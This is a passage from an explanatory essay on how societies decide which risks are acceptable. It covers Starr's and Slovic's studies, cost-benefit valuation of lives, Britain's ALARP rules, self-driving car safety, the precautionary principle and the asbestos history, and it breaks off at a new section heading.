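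Where the points fell depended heavily on Starr's assumptions. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. An estimate based on the industry's output gave about $100. He also counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, though many drivers would say they choose to drive.

The main problem is that people put up with many risks they do not accept, and better data would not solve it. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, and a family may live beside a polluting factory without knowing what comes out of the chimney. As Otway and Cohen point out, accident records show how large the risks were, but not how people perceived them at the time. The method also makes it hard to criticize the past, because it counts any long-standing risk as acceptable.

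### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people instead, a method called expressed preferences. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Each person judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial.

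Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this number to get an acceptable level. For example, a technology with a perceived risk of 100 that had to be four times safer would have an acceptable level of 25.

Participants judged that an activity should be safer in about half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40% and that it could be riskier in 10%. This counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. The results gave more support to his idea that people accept more risk for a greater benefit. The correlation between perceived benefit and acceptable risk was positive but modest, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

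The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether the risk was voluntary, immediate, controllable, new, likely to kill many people at once, dreaded and usually fatal, and how well scientists and the people exposed understood it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. "Dread risk" combined catastrophe, fatality and gut-level fear, while "unknown risk" combined novelty, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor knowledge. In later studies, lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits were also associated with dread.

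Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study online in 2013 and analysed the answers of 75 Americans. Some of the average ratings show why people react so differently to nuclear power and X-rays, although both involve radiation.

| Rating | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |
| Control (1 = uncontrollable, 7 = controllable) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
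| Newness (1 = new, 7 = old) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Catastrophe (1 = kills one at a time, 7 = kills many at once) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Dread (1 = common, 7 = dreaded) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (the correlation was 0.83). However, Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find that people accepted more risk from more beneficial activities. Some of their figures are odd. Both halves of the sample apparently wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, but accepted handguns and smoking more or less as they were. Those answers may be sincere, but the table may also contain an error, and I would not put much weight on the missing link between benefit and accepted risk until somebody has checked the figures.

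Slovic extended the research to 81 hazards in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He found that dread mattered most, and that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. He also argued that people treat accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little lasting alarm, because people understand railways, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can make people think nobody has it under control.

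Experts and lay people judge risk differently. *Rating the Risks*, an earlier study by the same group, found that experts' ratings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, and concluded that experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed these estimates only moderately. Students and League of Women Voters members rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts rated it much lower.

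Some of this difference came from how many deaths lay people expected in a disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident, not counting later cancers. Asking people only how risky something is cannot show whether they give disasters extra weight, which is a value judgement, or expect more deaths, which is a factual estimate that can be wrong.

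### Putting a price on safety

Cost-benefit analysts put the costs of a safety measure and the harm it prevents into money and compare them. For deaths, they use the value of a prevented fatality. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million for a measure that can be expected to prevent one death:

£20 ÷ (1/100,000) = £2,000,000

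This is a price for many small reductions in risk. It is not what anyone would accept in exchange for being killed, and it does not measure what a particular life is worth.

In recent years, British government departments have valued preventing one death at roughly £2 million, while the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. American estimates rely heavily on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, a form of revealed preference, whereas the British figure comes from surveys. The objections to both methods apply here too. A worker who cannot find a safer job may seem to place little value on safety, and survey respondents may never have thought about a risk of 1 in 100,000.

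The best argument for using such a figure is that governments already put a price on safety, often without noticing. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991) reports that American car regulations once assumed spending $30,000 for each passenger saved, while steel industry rules assumed $5 million for each worker. At those rates, the money that saved one steelworker could have saved about 167 car passengers. There may be good reasons to spend more to prevent some deaths than others, but they probably don't justify a difference that large.

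Another difficulty for cost-benefit analysis is that the people who lose are often not the people who gain. *El riesgo tecnológico* (Pau, 2023) gives the example of a town that accepts a rubbish dump in return for new public facilities. Where such compensation is not possible, analysts ask whether the total benefit is large enough that the winners could compensate the losers. The losers may reasonably object that they have not actually been compensated. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis for directing limited resources, but also tells officials to find out what the public is worried about and why.

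### British limits and ALARP

Britain combines this kind of calculation with fixed limits. The system began with a 1986 report by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE noted in its response that calling an industrial risk "tolerable" was new. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to control it.

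HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three kinds of standard, each with a weakness, and uses all three in its framework. A fixed limit protects every individual, but can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits uses resources well, but sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and would force a furniture maker to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

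| Region | Annual risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must change or stop, except for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Less than about 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

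In practice, few activities come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore comes from the requirement to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, explains that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

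The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. It requires an employer to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Companies usually meet this duty by following established good practice, and need a detailed calculation only when good practice does not settle which precautions are required.

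Suppose that a factory has 50 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. New equipment would halve the risk to 1 in 20,000 for 20 years. The number of deaths it would prevent is

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.05

At £2 million for each prevented fatality, the benefit is

0.05 × £2,000,000 = £100,000

This leaves out injuries and any discounting of future benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject equipment that cost £250,000. ALARP might still require it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed multiplier, but at the Sizewell B inquiry the nuclear inspectorate suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers. The company would then have to spend up to

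3 × £100,000 = £300,000

or £300 per worker per year. For members of the public, the inspectorate suggested a factor of 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the limit in this example would be £1 million. The multiplier can therefore matter more than the estimate of deaths, and its size is a judgement about how much the people who create a risk should do for those exposed to it.

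Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that some decisions depend more on public feeling than on numbers. After four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. Few people had died in such activities before, but the public expected a very high standard of care from organizations that take young people on them.

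ALARP gives less guidance about new technologies. HSE expects companies to consider only hazards that are "a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm". Companies therefore don't have to list every remote possibility, but they may be unable to foresee the most serious danger of something nobody has used before.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Neither limits on individual risk nor totals of expected deaths distinguish between many small accidents and one large one. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of dying because of it, that risk is well within the British limit for the public. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, which could mean one death every ten years or one accident every 10,000 years that kills 1,000 people.

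Some regulators therefore add a separate limit. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites set a maximum frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, and 1 in 10 million a year for those that kill a hundred or more. An accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer, so the guidelines give large disasters more weight than expected deaths alone would.

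Safety limits that give extra weight to large accidents have a practical basis, because such accidents can overwhelm hospitals. But whether an activity meets these limits depends on where the regulator draws its boundary. An owner might satisfy the limit by dividing one large plant into several smaller ones at different sites, even if the expected number of deaths stayed the same.

Nuclear regulators can also limit the chance of an accident without counting deaths. In the United States, operators must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, contrast this with advanced AI, where companies have mostly regulated themselves.

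### At least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers use a comparative rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. The comparison covers the whole system, so a driverless train may have a new kind of failure if other improvements make up for it.

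Requiring a new technology to be at least as safe as the existing system avoids having to decide how much a life is worth or what risk is acceptable in the abstract. It also prevents the technology from making things worse overall. However, somebody has to choose which existing system to compare it with, and there may not be a good match. If the existing system is very dangerous, a slightly safer replacement will pass even when it could cheaply be made much safer. A technology can also reduce total deaths while exposing some people to more danger than before.

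### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test for these standards because there is so much data on human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a version of the "at least as good" rule, aiming for safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

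Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company's figures up to September 2025, covering 127 million miles, show a reduction of about 90%. The evidence comes from Waymo and covers only places where it chose to operate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

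Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so human drivers would have had only one or two over Waymo's 127 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

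The public seems to want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. They estimated from the answers that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's 90% reduction in serious injuries makes its cars ten times as safe on that measure, which would be enough to be tolerable but far short of what those respondents hoped for.

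Psychological research suggests why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. Passengers have no control over the car, and the technology is new. Many people also think they drive better than average, so a car only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

But waiting can do harm too. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves modelled what would happen if America allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver. In nearly all of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer, partly because the cars improved faster once they were on the road. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore favour allowing them early. The result depends on companies continuing to improve their cars after getting permission to sell them.

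ALARP would keep pressure on carmakers to improve safety. Even if a car is ten times as safe as a human driver, its maker should still fix a software fault that kills a few pedestrians a year if the repair is cheap. Because the cars share software, the same mistake could also cause crashes in thousands of them at once, and this risk would not show up in the average crash rate until it happened. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not chosen to use the car, so a regulator should check that their risk has fallen as well.

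### Who should decide

The standards differ partly because experts and the public often disagree. In *Risk within Reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue for relying more on calculation. They say society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorist attacks and traces of carcinogens, and does too little about ordinary ones, such as cars and diet. More people die when money goes to the most frightening risks instead of those it could reduce most.

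Shrader-Frechette thinks this gives experts too much credit. They often contrast the "perceived" risk that worries the public with the "actual" risk, by which they usually mean an average annual probability of death. But choosing that measure is a value judgement, because the measure leaves out consent, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Experts also have to make judgements when they decide which harms to look for and how to estimate them.

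Her position, "scientific proceduralism", is that decisions about risk should be both scientific and democratic. She does not treat all opinions about risk as equally good. She accepts that many people know too little science, and she criticizes the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for reducing risk to a social construct. She also accepts the use of calculation. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, she blames the method's failings on the biases of the people who use it.

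A democratic procedure can still produce bad results. Shrader-Frechette reports that in the 1980s only 10 to 12% of Americans would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste facility. Each town may have good reasons to refuse, but the waste has to go somewhere, and it may end up in the town with the least political influence.

The philosopher Sabine Roeser defends the public's emotions as well as its judgement. According to Pau, she argues that moral emotions about risk are not irrational and that decision-makers should consider them alongside expert advice. Roeser thinks emotions can help people see moral facts. Indignation may alert someone to the unfairness of putting a dump in a poor neighbourhood, and sympathy may make clear what an accident would mean for its victims. An expert who felt nothing might correctly estimate the number of deaths but miss what was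 morally wrong with the plan. She agrees that people should correct fears based on factual mistakes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that strong emotions make people neglect probability. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18. The students apparently thought about the shock and hardly noticed how likely it was. The questions were hypothetical, but the pattern resembles what happens when a frightening and very rare danger dominates public debate.

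Roeser could accept this result, because the students were wrong about how much the probability mattered and their fear was not a moral emotion. Another of Sunstein's examples is harder for her to explain. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, a driver with the first airbag had a 2% chance of dying, while a driver with the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Most people chose the first, even though it carried nearly twice the risk of death. They seem to have felt that a safety device that kills is a kind of betrayal, which is a moral emotion, but acting on it here would lead to more deaths.

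Roeser can say that people should examine their emotions and that they will reject some of them as a result. A driver who saw the totals of 2% and 1.01% side by side might well change airbags. But Roeser then needs a way to tell which emotions to trust, and Pau considers the conflict between emotions and reasons one of the main unsolved difficulties for her approach. Sunstein has a similar problem. He wants governments to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on fear, but he can only use it to show people how many more lives would be lost if their preference were followed. He cannot use it to determine whether they are wrong to care about a betrayal or an unfair risk.

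## Acting before the evidence is complete

A regulator can hold a factory to a limit on deaths only if somebody can estimate the risk. With a new chemical or machine, the first sign of danger may be a few sick animals or an odd instrument reading, and better evidence can take decades. In the meantime, the regulator has to decide whether the existing evidence is strong enough to justify acting to protect people.

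### False alarms and missed dangers

Anyone who judges whether something is dangerous can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or type I error, is a false alarm, such as grounding an aircraft whose engine is sound. A false negative, or type II error, is a missed danger, such as letting an aircraft fly with a cracked turbine blade. Demanding more proof before acting reduces false alarms but lets more dangers through.

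Scientists usually worry more about false positives than false negatives, because other researchers will build on any result they accept. By convention, they report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 1 time in 20, or 1 in 100. This convention does not protect against false negatives, which are especially likely when a study is small, as the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) explains.

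Suppose a disease normally affects 1 in 1,000 people and a chemical doubles the rate. Researchers who followed 1,000 exposed workers would expect two cases instead of one. But chance alone would produce two or more cases about 26% of the time, so they would probably report no significant effect. A careless reader might conclude that the chemical was safe.

### A threshold for acting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a suspected engine fault to show why practical decisions may need a different balance between false alarms and missed dangers than science does. Delaying a flight unnecessarily is much better than taking off with a faulty engine. Decision theory can express this comparison in numbers.

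Let p be the probability that the engine has a serious fault, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed danger. The table shows how much worse each outcome is than the result of the right decision.

| | The engine is faulty | The engine is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the aircraft | 0 | F |
| Let it fly | M | 0 |

Grounding the aircraft has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it fly has an expected cost of p × M. Grounding is therefore better when

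p × M > (1 − p) × F

p × (F + M) > F

p > F / (F + M)

Assume that a needless delay costs £100,000. Assume also that a faulty engine would cause a crash 1 time in 20 and that a crash would do £1 billion of harm, which makes M £50 million. The threshold is then

£100,000 / (£100,000 + £50,000,000) ≈ 0.002

The airline should ground the aircraft if the chance of a fault is more than about 0.2%. A mechanic who puts the chance at 1% should stop the flight, even though 99 out of 100 such alarms will be false. If the aircraft were evacuating hospital patients and a needless delay would do £5 million of harm, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and a 1% chance of a fault would no longer justify grounding it.

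To use the rule, a person only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Even that may be impossible for a new technology. The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, though here the airline pays for most false alarms and a crash would kill the passengers. And it covers only two options, when an hour's inspection might be better than either.

### Can scientists leave values to others?

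The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot just supply probabilities and leave officials to judge the possible harms. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of such errors and the harm they would do.

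Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report that a hypothesis is 80% probable, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. He also pointed out that people may use one hypothesis to make many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, and said that anyone who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. Jeffrey thought that someone could be fairly confident of a hypothesis without also accepting a second claim about their confidence.

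In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make before they have a probability to report. One of her examples was a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Other pathologists later re-examined the study's liver slides and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline growths as cancer risks false positives, and one who dismisses them risks false negatives. Any probability calculated from the study will reflect how the pathologist classified those growths.

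Jeffrey's defenders could ask the pathologists to report the borderline slides separately. This would work if there were only a few such choices, but *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate that an average risk assessment needs at least 50 assumptions. With two options for each, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations. Analysts can test the assumptions that matter most, but they have to decide which those are.

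In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence scientists ask for, but cannot take the place of evidence. A manufacturer's hope that dioxin is harmless, for example, is no reason to think that it is.

### The precautionary principle in law

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that permit or require protective action before scientists have established a danger. Its best-known legal versions are rules about how to treat incomplete evidence, and do not require governments to avoid every risk.

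The first major international version of the precautionary principle came from a 1987 conference on North Sea pollution, where ministers declared that they might need to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of harm. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies to the environment generally. Under it, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the same year, the member states of the European Union amended their treaty to base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, but they did not define it.

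The European Commission explained in 2000 how it would use the principle, which it also applied to human, animal and plant health. Officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and act only if it gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Their measures must

- be proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- not discriminate between similar cases;
- be consistent with similar measures already in force;
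- take account of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- remain open to review as new data arrive; and
- allow officials to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

Even weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, have had opponents, although Sunstein considers these versions trivial because, he argues, everyone already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up and funded an apparently independent group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which argued that governments should not act on a suspected danger without full proof. Its main purpose was to cast doubt on the evidence about passive smoking.

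The precautionary principle also has more force when other laws require governments to protect health. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and parts of those restrictions would have had no legal basis without the principle. The court held that authorities must put health, safety and the environment before economic interests.

### Who has to prove what

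About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread Statement in Wisconsin in 1998. It goes further than Rio, which only removes an excuse for doing nothing. Wingspread says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. As Raffensperger and colleagues explain it, companies would have to show that a technology was safe or necessary and had no better alternative. They compare this with the rules for medicines, which manufacturers must show to be safe and effective before selling them.

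A burden of proof does not have to mean proof beyond all doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes this point in reply to the common objection that nobody can prove that anything is completely safe. Lawmakers can set a lower standard, and different standards for the two sides. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk but required manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt.

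The burden of proof matters most when there is hardly any evidence, because it determines what happens in the meantime. It also affects who looks for evidence. If a product stays on sale until somebody proves it harmful, its maker has little reason to pay for tests that might reveal harm. A report that Tickner cited in 1997 found that 71% of some 3,000 widely produced chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. Governments have not always filled such gaps. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), the EU spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3% of that went to research on possible hazards.

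If companies bear the whole burden of proof, people who could benefit from a safe product must wait while it is tested. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would have to provide information about its product to get approval.

### A direct route from data to policy

Hansson has proposed a model for acting on incomplete evidence without lowering the standards of science. Scientists add a claim to the established body of knowledge, which he calls the corpus, only when the data strongly support it. Policymakers normally rely on the corpus, but if the data suggest a danger without proving it, they can base a decision directly on the data.

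In one example, farmers' suppliers test nanoparticles in pig feed, and some of the pigs develop liver cancer. A moisturizing cream for babies contains the same particles. Toxicologists find no sign that the particles pass through healthy skin, but they have no data on infected or diseased skin. They cannot say that the cream causes cancer, but the safety agency could still reasonably have the particles removed from skin products until it knows more.

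Policymakers who use the direct route should consider the same kinds of evidence as scientists do and judge its strength in the same way. Only the amount of evidence they require may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it would be a strange coincidence if science and policy always needed the same amount.

Douglas's argument makes this separation harder to maintain, because judging the strength of the evidence may itself involve choosing which errors to risk. If pathologists count every doubtful growth as cancer and regulators then apply a low threshold, the two groups have allowed for the same error twice. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, raises a similar objection to the philosopher Daniel Steel's view that precaution should guide both research and regulation. Regulators can reduce the danger of double-counting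 by asking scientists how they treated doubtful cases.

### Three limits

Hansson accepts that the legal principle is not enough when there are similar dangers on both sides, and thinks decision-makers then need other principles for weighing them. For example, insecticides poison farm workers and damage the environment, but giving them up can lead to crop failures or more malaria. Critics say that a strict precautionary rule would forbid both options.

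Sometimes there is also a third option. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites from cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how the government instead required producers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that hinders the formation of the carcinogens. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of them. A cancer patient may have no such option if the only effective treatment can cause another cancer.

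The second limit is that precautions can outlast the doubts that justified them. Hansson says European law on genetically modified crops still reflects the uncertainties of the 1970s. American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin lasted from 1977 until 2000, although research had shown that the way it caused bladder cancer in rats did not apply to people. The Commission's fifth condition requires officials to review such measures, but legislatures are slow to change laws. Hansson therefore favours laws that officials can adjust to new knowledge without another vote.

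Finally, the principle must exclude mere possibilities. Hansson requires scientific evidence that makes a particular danger more plausible than other possibilities that nobody can rule out. Large studies have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and the paper that started the scare was fraudulent. Nobody can prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a case of autism, but nobody can prove this of strawberries either, and nobody can rule out that the vaccine protects against autism. The suspicion that some nanoparticles are harmful does meet Hansson's requirement, because of what we know about asbestos fibres.

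This requirement also prevents a misuse of the action threshold. If M is large enough, the threshold F / (F + M) is close to zero, so almost any story about a catastrophe seems to justify action. But without evidence favouring one story over another, someone can invent an equally terrible result of acting.

But a test based on evidence of particular dangers cannot protect people from a danger that nobody has thought of. Before 1974 no scientist had suggested that the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans could destroy the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency argues that regulators could have noticed other warning signs. The chemicals were new, and because they lasted a long time and spread everywhere, any harm they did would be hard to reverse. These facts were a reason to look for dangers and to be careful about the amount released, even though they were not evidence of a particular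 danger.

### Late lessons and the case of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards, including radiation, asbestos and ozone-destroying chemicals. A second volume followed in 2013. Of the 34 case studies in the two volumes, the agency counts only five as examples of precautionary action. Most of the others describe warnings that governments and companies ignored or acted on late.

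The history of asbestos in Britain shows how long early warnings can go unheeded. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later the doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now more careful about dust. Nobody investigated the other nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

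The British government did not order a study of asbestos workers' health until the late 1920s. Of the 363 workers studied, a quarter had asbestosis, a lung disease, as did 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to just two prosecutions by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Researchers in South Africa then linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer. Their cases included children who had played on waste dumps. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

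The diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear, which was part of the difficulty. By the time researchers could show that a certain level of dust was harmful, factories had usually reduced it, and owners could say that the new level was safe, a claim that would take decades more to disprove.

Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch study for Greenpeace, not a neutral source, which estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people in the Netherlands and saved 41 billion guilders. Asbestos did protect buildings from fire and make brakes work better, but most of its uses had substitutes by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s.

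The precautionary principle would have helped most before 1930, when the evidence of asbestosis was suggestive but incomplete. Even a survey of the workers could have shown how serious the problem was. After 1930 the government had good evidence. Its main failures were hardly enforcing its rules and leaving out many of the people at greatest risk, and lowering the standard of proof would not have solved either problem.

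### Have false alarms been rare?

Steel uses cases like these to argue for the precautionary principle. He says policymakers who keep making the same kind of serious mistake should look for a way to correct it. He finds many long, harmful delays in dealing with environmental dangers, but few cases of hasty and seriously harmful regulation. In many supposed examples of excessive precaution, governments had never regulated the product. Where they had regulated it, the measures were mostly limited, cheap and easy to reverse, like the labels on saccharin.

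The European Environment Agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so its cases cannot show how often early warnings are right. The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner later searched for false alarms themselves and found 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists were now highly confident that the supposed danger did not exist. Four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the rest, nobody had regulated the activity, critics had considered only some of its risks, or the decision involved weighing one danger against another.

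This is good evidence that critics often exaggerate, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because an unsettled case may still prove to be a false alarm. The definition also leaves out costly rules against small but real risks, which make up much of what critics object to.

Acting on a false alarm can also be a reasonable decision. One of the four false alarms began in 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and officials believed that every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines for the whole population. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when it became clear that there would be no epidemic, and the programme caused some deaths.

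The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the threshold for acting was

$135 million / ($135 million + $3,500 million) ≈ 0.04

Officials who thought an epidemic was more than about 4% likely had a reasonable case for vaccinating people. Accounting for harm from the vaccine would raise that threshold. The officials can still be criticized for never properly discussing one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

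Delays can cause harm that is hard to see. Another of the four false alarms concerned food irradiation, which kills dangerous bacteria but which American regulators were reluctant to allow. People who got food poisoning as a result had no way of knowing that irradiation would have prevented it. In a 2019 study, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined the effects of Japan shutting down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in cold weather. The economists estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

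Steel's argument also supports a narrower principle than the one he defends. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the historical cases concern government policy on catastrophic threats to health and the environment with a plausible mechanism. But Steel also applies the principle to pre-emptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet, uses that would need a separate justification.

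I think Steel has the stronger argument on pollution and industrial chemicals. He can explain why delay was so common there: an influential industry stood to lose money immediately, while the harm was uncertain, distant or far in the future. This explanation works less well for a technology that is not yet on sale, because it may have no established industry to defend it, and the people it would help often do not know that it could help them.

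## Precaution as a rule for choosing

Officials who agree to act on incomplete evidence still have to decide what to do. The legal versions of the precautionary principle give them little help, because they mainly rule out lack of proof as an excuse for waiting. Some philosophers have therefore tried to turn precaution into a decision rule, which selects one of several options based on their possible outcomes. Such a rule should work without exact probabilities, because there are often no trusted ones for a new danger.

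### A dying lake

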